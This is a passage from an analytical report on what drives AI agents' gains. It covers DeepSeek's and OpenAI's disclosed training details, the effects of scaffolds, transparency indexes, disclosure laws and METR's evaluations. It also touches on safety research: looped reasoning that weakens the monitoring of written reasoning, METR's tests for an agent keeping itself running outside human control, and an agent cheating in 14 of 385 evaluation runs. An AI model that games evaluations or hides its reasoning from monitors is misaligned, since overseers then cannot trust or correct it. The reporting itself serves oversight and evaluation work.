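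The difference matters because agents read far more than they write. In the login bug, the model wrote a few short commands and edits but read whole files and test logs. V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, and it skips most of the computation in the last 20 for text it only reads. DeepSeek also shrank the cache of intermediate results that lets the model avoid reprocessing the whole history at every step. The main part of the cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what the previous Flash model needed. For a full context window of a million tokens, that is about 0.9 gigabytes.

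These changes reduce the compute each step uses but don't make any single step more accurate. A developer can use the freed compute for longer runs or for more attempts during reinforcement learning. A benchmark that records only pass rates under generous limits would not show the improvement.

DeepSeek used 45 trillion tokens of text and images for pre-training. At six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training took 6 × 16 billion × 45 trillion, or about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The hypothetical cluster of 30,000 chips in the previous section would finish this computation in about four days. The formula leaves out the image encoder, all post-training and abandoned experiments, so the whole project took more computation.

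DeepSeek reports that the resulting base model matches the base version of its larger V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, and does 5% to 10% better on held-out tests. It has a third as many parameters as V4-Pro and a quarter as many active ones. Reinforcement learning and scaffolds can't explain this result, because both are base models. DeepSeek credits better training data, but it also changed the architecture, so the comparison doesn't show how much the data contributed.

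Post-training had three stages. DeepSeek trained the model on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning, and finished with on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model. "On-policy" means that the student writes the text itself, and the training compares its choices with the teacher's at every token. In the usual form, the student tries to reduce

loss = average over the student's attempts of [ Σₜ Σₐ π(a | xₜ) ln( π(a | xₜ) / π_T(a | xₜ) ) ]

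Here π(a | xₜ) is the probability that the student gives to token a after the input xₜ, and π_T is the teacher's probability for the same token. The loss is zero when the two agree everywhere. Suppose the student is equally likely to run the tests or start editing, while the teacher would run the tests 90% of the time. If each choice were a single token, this difference would add 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, to the loss. Training then pushes the student towards running the tests, whether or not that attempt succeeded. Reinforcement learning usually gives one reward for a whole attempt, which makes it hard to tell which choices helped. Distillation avoids much of this problem, but it needs a teacher that already makes better choices.

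DeepSeek writes that this post-training "introduces no algorithmic innovation" over the methods it used for V4. It attributes all the substantive changes to the data pipeline, software that automatically generates tasks and builds RL environments. DeepSeek then scaled up the data, the tasks and the number of attempts. A company has little to gain from playing down its own inventiveness, so this claim is more credible than most in a technical report. It is about the learning method and doesn't rule out changes to the reward, such as the penalty on long reasoning. If the claim is right, the agent improved in post-training mainly because it got more practice. That fits Patel's argument that progress is fastest where a developer can copy the environment and replay it thousands of times.

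DeepSeek's summary of the recipe describes the architecture precisely, down to the bytes in the cache, and gives the total for pre-training. DeepSeek credits post-training with the gains but doesn't quantify it in the summary, writing only that it "progressively" increased data, tasks and attempts. The summary also doesn't compare the model with a version trained without the new environments.

DeepSeek also claims that the model can complete over 95% of real-world tasks, but it doesn't describe a test behind the figure. The claim may hold if most everyday tasks are easy, but the model passed 74.2% of the DeepSWE tasks in its best scaffold, and DeepSeek says it still trails much larger models on expert scientific work. Outsiders can download the weights and test the model on their own tasks.

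### What OpenAI discloses about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November. The launch page for the earlier model, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which would describe almost any leading model of the past two years.

According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Russian-language news item, Astra was the first model that OpenAI trained with more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate data centre in Texas. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* identifies them as Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Outsiders can't estimate training compute from the chip count without knowing how long the run lasted and what share of peak speed the chips achieved. The count also doesn't show how OpenAI divided the work between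 pre-training and reinforcement learning.

We can learn more about GPT-6.2 Astra from its prices than from OpenAI's description of it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had cut its prices by 20% for new input and for output, and by 60% for cached input, which is text that its service has already processed. These cuts alone can't explain the saving, because even a run made up entirely of cached input would still have cost 40% as much as before. The new agent must also have used fewer tokens or drawn more of them from the cache. Training, a lower reasoning setting or a better scaffold could each have reduced the number of tokens, so we can't tell from the prices how the agent became more economical.

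The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra is mostly about what the model can do. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra is its first publicly released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement under the Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In the tests behind the rating, the model had to find out why real OpenAI experiments had failed, write faster programs for an OpenAI chip, shorten the training of a small language model and improve an already trained one on a fixed budget. The results bear on how much Astra could help build its successors, but give no information about how Astra itself was trained.

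### The reports of "recurrent depth"

The most specific claim about Astra's design came from the press. *Astra* (Reece, 2026), a blog post from the day before the launch, summarises a report by the technology publication The Information that the model uses recurrent depth. Engineers also call such a model a looped transformer.

The fixed stack of layers in a leading model is probably around 100 deep, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. When a problem needs more processing than one pass allows, a reasoning model writes down an intermediate result as text and reads it back on the next pass. A looped model can skip the writing. It sends its internal state, a list of thousands of numbers, back through the same layers:

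h₍ᵣ₊₁₎ = F(hᵣ), for r = 0, 1, …, R − 1

F is the block of layers, hᵣ is the internal state after r passes, and R is the number of passes. A block of 100 layers that runs three times does 300 layers of processing with the parameters of 100. The internal state can also carry more detail than a written word. But people can't read it, whereas they can check written reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

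Gai and colleagues' argument about scaffolds concerned models of fixed depth. A loop with a fixed number of passes makes a model deeper, but the model's depth is still fixed. If the number of passes could grow with the size of the problem, the argument would no longer apply, and a single model call might do some of the work that now takes a scaffold many calls.

Looping would also make two of the measurements described earlier less reliable. The formula for training compute counts one pass per token, so it would give too low a figure for a looped model. Ord's method of separating training from longer reasoning measures reasoning by the length of the output, so it would miss any reasoning inside the loop. A model that produces fewer tokens would therefore not necessarily be doing less reasoning.

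OpenAI has confirmed much less than this. In the passage Reece quotes, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, neither confirms nor denies the architecture. He calls the monitoring of written reasoning "fragile" and says it is getting worse "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Mint reports, however, that OpenAI has admitted it can monitor Astra less well than the previous model. A loop could cause this decline, but so could the other reasons Pachocki mentions.

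According to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish article that relays TechCrunch's coverage, the use of the technique in Astra is limited for now. OpenAI disputed suggestions that it was moving to reasoning that people can't follow at all. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) explains the technique in detail but treats its use in Astra as a rumour, while Astral Codex Ten writes as if it were established. Most of this coverage seems to go back to The Information's report, so the articles add little independent confirmation. Even if the report is correct, nobody outside OpenAI has compared Astra with a version that doesn't loop, so there is no basis for saying how much of the gains came from the technique.

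### Models trained for their maker's scaffold

A model that learns through reinforcement learning has to practise inside some scaffold, and a company that makes both can use its own. This might give the company an advantage, partly because the model gets used to particular tools. If a model got 1% of its edits wrong with the editing tool it trained on and 2% wrong with an unfamiliar one, and couldn't repair its mistakes, it would complete a 50-edit task without an error 61% of the time with the familiar tool and 36% with the other. The company can also study failed runs and fix either the model or the scaffold, whichever is easier to change.

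The developer may also have information to pass to the model, such as the model's own earlier reasoning. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* attributes the gap between Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games to whether the model kept its internal reasoning between moves. The Provider Adapter scaffold let it do so, while the Standard scaffold removed the reasoning after every move. An independent scaffold can preserve a closed model's reasoning only if the developer's service allows it.

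It is harder to establish how much joint training happens. OpenAI made GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for use in Codex, and DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash in several scaffolds. For Claude, CORE-Bench's developers could only suggest that Anthropic had tuned its 4.5 models to Claude Code. The measured advantage of using a maker's own scaffold is also inconsistent. Opus 4.5 did much better in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, but METR found no significant benefit from Claude Code or Codex over its own scaffolds. DeepSeek's model did best with little more than a command line. To isolate the effect of joint training, a researcher would need to test the same model before and after it, in both the maker's scaffold and an unfamiliar one, and only the companies have the earlier versions.

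OpenAI's launch figures for Astra combine the effects of a new model and an updated Codex. The company changed Codex to speed up its control of a computer, and it reports that Astra in the new Codex finished web tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the old one. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would also have to report results for the old model in the new Codex and the new model in the old one. Adnkronos' *OpenAI presenta il nuovo modello GPT-6 Astra* describes another addition to Codex at the launch, an experimental memory that keeps project notes when the agent starts a new context window.

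Comparisons between model generations have the same weakness. Raschka compares Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 71% and 98% on the benchmark's public games when run in Rodionov's scaffolds. The scores are not directly comparable because the sets of games differ, but the new model is unlikely to account for the whole 92-point gap.

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, so outsiders could study its scaffold as they already could Codex CLI's. Source code shows what a scaffold puts into the model's input, which tools it offers and when it stops a run. It doesn't show whether Anthropic trained Claude inside that software, because the evidence for that is in the training records and perhaps the weights. Reading the code is also a poor way to judge which parts matter, and only experiments can show how much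 each part changes the score. For example, Lin and colleagues' rewritten instructions lowered the score when added on their own.

### What agents contribute to building the next model

InfoCity reports that Astra was also the first model that earlier models played a "substantial role" in training. OpenAI has published two sets of measurements of that role. In September, it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Human direction was still considerable, as people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months.

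The more demanding figures, including the rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, come from the November report and cover tasks that agents completed on their own. OpenAI also broke down success rates by type of work, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives two of the rates below.

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
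| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

The 29% success rate for environments is compatible with DeepSeek's account, in which automatic construction of environments was central, if software can detect the bad ones. A pipeline that makes a thousand attempts and keeps the 290 that work is still productive, but a researcher who asks for one particular environment will usually have to step in.

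The rise in the averages is hard to interpret because success rates differ between kinds of work. Suppose a sample contained only monitoring and serving code, and monitoring made up 20% of the tasks. At the rates in the table, the average success would be 36%. If monitoring rose to 60% of the tasks, the average would be 57%, although no agent had improved. OpenAI warned of such changes in delegation, and its September data suggest that one occurred. Between January and August, the use of agents grew notably in technical help and monitoring, the kinds of work with the highest success rates. But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, and OpenAI compares tasks of similar length, which removes part of the effect.

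Outsiders can't repeat the scoring because the tasks are private. In the September analysis, an AI agent judged whether each session had succeeded, and OpenAI left out sessions with an unclear outcome. If there were 46 successes, 54 failures and 30 unclear sessions, the reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 58%. The task lengths were also estimates.

OpenAI's staff also used far more computing power over the same months. At customer prices, the median researcher's daily use of agents rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Some of the gain in success may therefore come from more reasoning or more attempts per task rather than better models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* points out that growth in measurable research activity doesn't by itself establish faster scientific progress. OpenAI was similarly cautious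 in September, noting that researchers were running more experiments than ever but also had much more computing power.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra and said the models helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another claimed the main idea but said it began to work well only after Codex suggested a modification. The post-training and safety-monitoring researchers credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

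These accounts depend on memory, and people tend to remember their own part in a joint effort best. The researchers also decided which ideas counted as central. Central ideas may be a poor measure of what agents contribute. If DeepSeek is right that its post-training improved without any new method, agents could speed up progress a great deal by generating tasks, building environments and monitoring training runs, even if they contribute no central ideas.

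Anthropic instead measures how much of its research and development Claude "leads". According to Scripps News, Claude leads a task when it can turn a high-level request into a finished result while a person mainly reviews and approves. In September, Anthropic announced that this share was 26%, up from almost nothing in February. Claude plays some part in 90% of the work, and about 30,000 agents are active at any time. No task that Anthropic measured ran without human supervision. Anthropic notes that it used its own models for the ratings, and Naam complains that it has published less detailed data than OpenAI.

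OpenAI's 46% is the success rate on tasks that people chose to give to agents, while Anthropic's 26% is a share of all its research and development. If researchers delegated 57% of their work and agents completed 46% of that alone, agents would have done 26% of the total. The two companies could therefore be at much the same stage, though an exact match is unlikely because Anthropic's looser condition allows for supervision.

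### From tasks to the pace of progress

A simple formula relates the help that agents give to the speed of a whole research programme. If AI makes a share s of the work a times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/a)

If Claude's 26% of the work took no human time and the rest continued at the same pace, Anthropic would move 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Most of any larger speed-up would have to come from Claude's help with work that people still lead. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that held for the 90% of the work that involves Claude, the overall speed-up would be 5.7. METR estimated about 1.9 from benchmark scores, which would require a speed-up of only 2.1 on the same 90%. These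 calculations ignore other limits, such as waiting for chips, which could explain some of the gap between 5.7 and 1.9. According to Infobae, METR nevertheless considered the staff's ratings very weak evidence, because people gave them quickly in informal polls and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's.

Anthropic's official estimates were much lower than its staff's. The company had found no sustained twofold speed-up, but its later estimates rose towards that level within weeks. Mowshowitz traces them from at least 1.5 times in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card to about 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card. METR's estimate, which includes unreleased models, is higher at 1.9, though its overall range allows for a speed-up below two. Mowshowitz also says part of Anthropic's steeper trend may have come from catching up with OpenAI after a period behind it, which would make the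 trend weaker evidence of AI's contribution to research.

OpenAI sells the agents whose usefulness it reports, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR did its review, so both had commercial reasons to exaggerate. But METR concluded that the public risk report Anthropic published in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR had compared the report with a private version and other internal data. High figures can attract customers and investors, but they can also attract regulators and trigger a company's own safety commitments. Outsiders therefore can't correct for the companies' interests simply by marking their figures down.

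## What developers leave out and why

OpenAI and Anthropic publish much less than DeepSeek about how they build their models, and DeepSeek publishes less than some smaller companies. Since 2023, researchers from several American universities have measured these differences with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. "Foundation model" is their term for the kind of large general-purpose model that agents run on.

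### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published in December as the index's third edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator covers one fact about the company's main model, such as the computing power used in the final training run, and a company earns a point if it has disclosed enough about it. Seven companies wrote reports for the researchers, who compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time.

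The average score was just under 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. These three sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and DeepSeek 32, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. (One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 produce the reported average.)

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that the whole industry is opaque about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the effects on society. The table shows, for some of the companies, the share of indicators each satisfied.

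| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | DeepSeek | IBM | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company obtained its data | 8% | 25% | 33% | 17% | 100% | 31% |
| Size and make-up of the data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 100% | 15% |
| Computing power | 0% | 0% | 11% | 44% | 100% | 26% |
| Basic facts about the model, such as its size | 0% | 25% | 0% | 75% | 100% | 38% |
| Capabilities and their evaluation | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 40% |
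| Protections around the released model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 75% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose a lot about how they guard a finished model and very little about what went into it, while DeepSeek does the reverse. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute their final training runs used. The companies whose models probably used the most compute disclose the least about it.

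Twelve of the 13 companies published capability scores, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests.

IBM's report is an example of fuller disclosure. In it, IBM estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for finding good training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run, and $2 million for post-training and related experiments. A similar breakdown for a leading agent's model would do much to explain its gains. But Granite 3 8B is a small model, and IBM has less to lose by describing it.

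### What the fall from 58 to 40 measures

The average score fell 17 points from 58 in 2024, mostly because the set of companies scored changed. The nine companies in both editions fell by an average of only 5 or 6 points. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5, Amazon 2 and AI21 Labs fewer than 10, while IBM gained 31 and Writer 16. The other 11 or 12 points come from five companies leaving the Index and four joining it. The newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, averaged 21.5.

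Even the smaller fall is hard to interpret, because the researchers rewrote the indicators. Only 9 are unchanged, while 36 adapt old ones and 55 are new. Many are stricter. In 2024, for example, a company could earn a point with an incomplete description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. A few are more lenient, such as one that now requires companies to name only the five largest sources of each kind of data.

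The reporting method also changed. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. On average, company-written reports scored about twice as high as those the researchers compiled. Companies that write their own reports can reveal facts that outsiders could not have found, though they may also be more open to begin with.

Facts that a company published one year and withheld the next are better evidence of growing secrecy. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens using 6 × 10²³ operations, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power. Neither company gave this information in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the web page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

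The score is also an imperfect guide to how useful a disclosure is. Wan and colleagues count it as a regression that Meta gave the number of chips in 2024 but only their type and total running time in 2025. But the hardware formula for training compute uses total running time. Meta reported 7.38 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, whose peak speed is about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips ran at 40% of that peak, pre-training took roughly 10²⁵ operations.

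No 2026 edition seems to have appeared yet. Wan and colleagues' paper, published in a journal in 2026, is the 2025 edition. The newsletter Analytics Drift (2026) reports, apparently from Stanford's separate AI Index, that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI no longer disclose how large their latest models' datasets are or how long training took.

Open-weight releases leave gaps too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Some developers document their models much better than others. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on documentation criteria drawn from EU law. The average was 26.9 out of 42. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed to comply with that law, scored 38, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models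 scored 31. The two indexes measure different things, but OpenAI seems to document a model more fully when it releases the weights.

### The AI Agent Index

Most of the Transparency Index's indicators concern models, and agents have scaffolds as well. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 agents as products. They began with 95 candidates, and an agent had to meet four conditions to qualify:

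- it works with little supervision;
- it pursues a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own;
- it can change things in its environment, not just converse;
- it copes with vague instructions across a range of tasks.

The agent also had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming skills. Finally, either the product had to attract wide public interest or its developer had to be prominent, for example by being worth at least $1 billion. Claude Code qualified because it can do general work by writing code, but GitHub Copilot, which only helps with coding, did not. The final list has 12 chat-based agents, 5 that operate a browser or computer, and 13 that automate business processes.

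The researchers tried to fill in 45 fields for each agent, including its underlying model, tools, memory, level of autonomy and safety testing. They used public documents and developers' corrections, and ran no tests of their own. Of the 1,350 fields, 227 stayed empty because the researchers found no information. Most of the gaps were in safety, where 135 of 240 fields were empty, compared with about 8% of the other fields.

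Developers look fairly open about how their agents work, but the average completed field is only 14 words long. For example, a developer could fill in the memory field with "remembers earlier conversations" without explaining what the scaffold keeps, what it discards or when. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments on their entries.

Nearly all the agents depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A business-software company that builds an agent on Claude can describe its own scaffold in full, but it can't explain why the agent improved when Anthropic released a new model. For most of these products, that information is held by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which satisfied none of the indicators on the size and make-up of training data. The reliance on three model families also suggests that differences between these products owe a lot to their scaffolds. The Index doesn't measure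 performance, so it can't be used to confirm this.

### Which explanation each missing fact blocks

In the notation A = ⟨M, H⟩, the Transparency Index mostly covers M and the Agent Index mostly covers H. Explaining a gain in an agent's score requires facts about both M and H.

| Missing fact | What outsiders can't establish without it |
|---|---|
| Compute used for pre-training | Whether a bigger training run caused the gain |
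| Compute, tasks and rewards used in reinforcement learning | Whether more practice or a better method caused it |
| Training data and its overlap with the test | Whether better data caused it, or whether the model had seen the answers |
| The model that post-training started from | How much post-training added |
| Reasoning effort and tokens per attempt | Whether longer reasoning caused it |
| The scaffold behind each score | Whether the surrounding software caused it |

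Disclosing one change doesn't show how much the others contributed. Suppose a new agent's time horizon is four times its predecessor's, and the company reveals that it doubled its pre-training compute. Reinforcement learning, reasoning effort and the scaffold could still account for anything from almost none of the gain to nearly all of it, because nobody outside the company knows how much the extra compute contributed by itself.

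Companies would therefore have to publish comparisons as well as inputs, such as scores for the same model before and after reinforcement learning in the same scaffold. The Transparency Index covers the measured effect of post-training in only one area, safety measures. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI all publish these results, so companies can evidently report such comparisons when they want to. A comparison of capabilities would also reveal less than the training recipe.

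### The reasons for secrecy

Companies mostly cite competition. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method because of the competitive landscape and safety. Anthropic told Wan and colleagues that it withheld information on 27 of the 100 indicators to protect "competitive advantages and intellectual property".

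Google argued more specifically that the number of training operations, together with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the data, could show competitors its approach and help attackers reverse-engineer the model. The formula for training compute supports the concern about competitors, because a rival who knows any two of the compute, the number of parameters and the number of tokens can work out the third. A company that publishes these figures at different times could therefore reveal one it meant to keep secret.

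A training recipe can also save a rival a lot of money. IBM spent as much on finding good training settings for Granite 3 8B as on the final pre-training run, and a rival who knew the settings could skip most of the search. If competitors could get the results of every failed experiment for free, companies would have less reason to pay for the experiments.

Rivals can also copy a model by training their own models on its outputs. In an experiment by Yue and colleagues, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed well ahead of the same model without that training. When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it listed competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the model's raw reasoning from users. The risk of copying is a good reason to withhold reasoning text, which the copying model learns from, but not to withhold the size of a training run.

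Security is another reason to withhold information. Google told Wan and colleagues that naming its data sources would make it easier for attackers to poison them. Harmful text planted on a website can affect a model only if the developer collects it, so a list of sources would show attackers where to plant it. But security seldom requires developers to withhold everything. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, disclose how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues believe a general description poses little or no security risk.

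Secrecy may also prevent misuse. In the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones and warn that people can tamper with the open models and use them without oversight. If a company published a training method that made agents much better at breaking into computers, developers could soon use it in models whose safeguards anyone can remove. This is the best reason for secrecy from the public's point of view, because everyone benefits from preventing misuse. But it applies to particular methods, and it is hard to see how an attacker would use the number of tokens in a training run.

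Wan and colleagues add a reason that companies seldom volunteer, the risk of lawsuits over training data. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Courts have not fully resolved when developers may train on copyrighted work without permission, and a list of sources would be useful evidence for anyone thinking of suing. A company's lawyers would be right to advise against publishing it, but withholding it protects the company at the expense of the people whose rights are in dispute.

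### The reasons for disclosure

The differences between companies are evidence that a company can at least survive disclosure. Writer, which keeps its weights closed, satisfied every indicator on computing power, and IBM satisfied every indicator on data and computing power. Wan and colleagues conclude that openness depends more on a company's own priorities than on pressures common to the industry. They also suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. But neither IBM nor Writer is competing to build the most capable model, so their example is weak evidence of what OpenAI would lose by disclosing more. DeepSeek is a better test because it published the architecture and data totals of V4.1-Flash, which still scored close to the leading closed models on coding.

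Zhang and colleagues argue that secrecy about scaffolds also misdirects research. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder counterpart to SWE-bench Verified, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the same scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, a gain about twice as large as the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores. If readers credit such a gain to the model, they conclude that money should go into training when a cheaper software change would have produced the same gain.

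Knowing where gains come from also matters for safety. Anyone can put a better scaffold around a model after its developer has tested and released it. If scaffolds add a lot, the tests before release understate what the model can eventually do, and regulators need to know by how much.

Secrecy may also hide more from the public than from rivals, because staff who move between AI companies take their experience with them. Companies also hire many of the people best placed to question them. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, notes several such hires, including Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who proposed transparency rules before joining OpenAI. Ball said he joined because people have to go inside the companies to understand the technology. Hashim worries that such hires leave too few informed critics outside.

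### Disclosing to fewer people, later or in a standard form

Companies could tell regulators or auditors what they won't tell the public. Hashim reports that in June 2026 Google called for government-overseen audits of leading models. Outsiders would benefit only if the auditor could publish its conclusions, as METR did in its redacted review of Anthropic. An auditor could usefully report, for example, that reinforcement learning accounted for about half of a gain.

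Officials also need to know what to ask for. According to Hashim, the White House told OpenAI in June to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6 and planned to approve early customers one by one. It was worried about cyberattacks but had no defined standards for what made a model safe to release. Officials can have this kind of power over a release without learning how the model improved.

Delayed publication would suit facts that quickly lose their commercial value. Mozilla estimates from METR's data that open-weight models reach a given time horizon about four months after closed ones. If a company disclosed a model's training compute and data size a year after release, free alternatives would usually have matched that model already. Some methods stay in use for several generations of models, so companies could reasonably withhold those for longer. The drawback of delay is that outsiders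 would understand each year's progress only a year later.

A company could also publish ratios instead of totals. The share of computing power that went to reinforcement learning, for example, would help show where a model's gains came from without revealing the total.

The easiest of these proposals to adopt may be a standard description of the scaffold behind each score. Zhang and colleagues want evaluators to disclose how the scaffold builds the model's input, handles its tool calls and checks its output. They would accept a comparison between models only if every model ran in the same scaffold or the researchers varied the scaffold systematically. They classify changes to scaffolds by layer: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability (what the scaffold records about a run) and verification.

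The experiments described earlier suggest that such a description should also give the step and token limits, the reasoning setting, whether the model keeps its earlier reasoning between steps, and how many scaffolds the evaluator tried before reporting the best one.

The case for secrecy is weakest here. OpenAI already publishes the source code of Codex CLI, and Claude Code's source is no longer secret. But a product's public code may not match the configuration behind a record score, so developers have to describe that configuration when they report the score.

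### What the law requires

Three laws now oblige developers to disclose information about advanced models. They differ in what the public sees and what only officials see.

| Law | Public | Officials only |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Summary of the training data | Architecture, size, training methods, data and compute, on request; serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework; a report with each new leading model | Safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use |
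| New York's RAISE Act | Safety protocols | Safety incidents |

The EU AI Act is the only one of the three with substantial duties about methods. These duties have applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, with penalties possible a year later. Developers must publish a summary of their training data on a form written by the EU's AI Office. They must list the main sources but can give the amount of data in ranges too broad for calculating training compute.

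Under the EU's AI Act, developers must write technical documentation that contains most of the facts that would help explain a gain. It covers the number of parameters, the training techniques and main design choices, the origin of the data, the compute and the training time. The AI Office can request this documentation but must keep it confidential. Developers of openly licensed models don't have to produce it unless their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

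A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply, and it encourages companies to consider making some of the documentation public. Seven of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index signed all of it and xAI signed part. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were among those that signed none of it, but the Act still applies to them if they offer their models in the EU. Wan and colleagues think the Code came too late to affect the companies' 2025 scores. They expect the compulsory data summary to raise scores on training data in the next edition, partly because they designed the indicators to match the form.

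California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and is mainly about safety. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may remove trade secrets from what they publish, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

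The threshold in SB 53 includes the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company has to track that total to know whether the law applies. But the law doesn't require the company to publish the total or describe its data or training methods.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

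The line between safety and methods is convenient for companies. The Singapore Consensus draws a similar line when it argues that rivals gain from sharing safety research, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. With agents, though, safety and methods are hard to separate. The EU and California both use training compute thresholds to decide which models need the closest attention, so a better scaffold alone could double an agent's time horizon without bringing its model any closer to either threshold.

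## How outsiders estimate what they are not told

Even where the law makes companies document their methods, the public won't see most of the documents. Outsiders therefore have to estimate how good the best agents are and why they improved. They test models themselves, use released or open-weight models as a guide to the rest, predict one benchmark from others, or give agents research questions whose answers nobody has published. Each method tends to produce different errors.

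### Testing with assurances from the developer

In November 2025, METR published a report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. METR assessed whether this model, or any that OpenAI might develop in the next six months, could make AI researchers more than ten times as fast or keep itself running outside human control. The evaluation took about two weeks. OpenAI told METR on 11 November which version of the model was final, and warned a day later that a bug might have affected it, so METR had to collect its main results again. METR sent OpenAI a first draft two days after the warning.

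The agent's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR could check some possible sources of error without OpenAI's help. For example, the agent cheated in 14 of 385 runs, and METR counted those as failures.

| Choice | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main result | 2 h 42 min |
| Leaving out seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Counting successful cheating as success | about 3 h 50 min |
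| Both of these changes | about 5 h 15 min |
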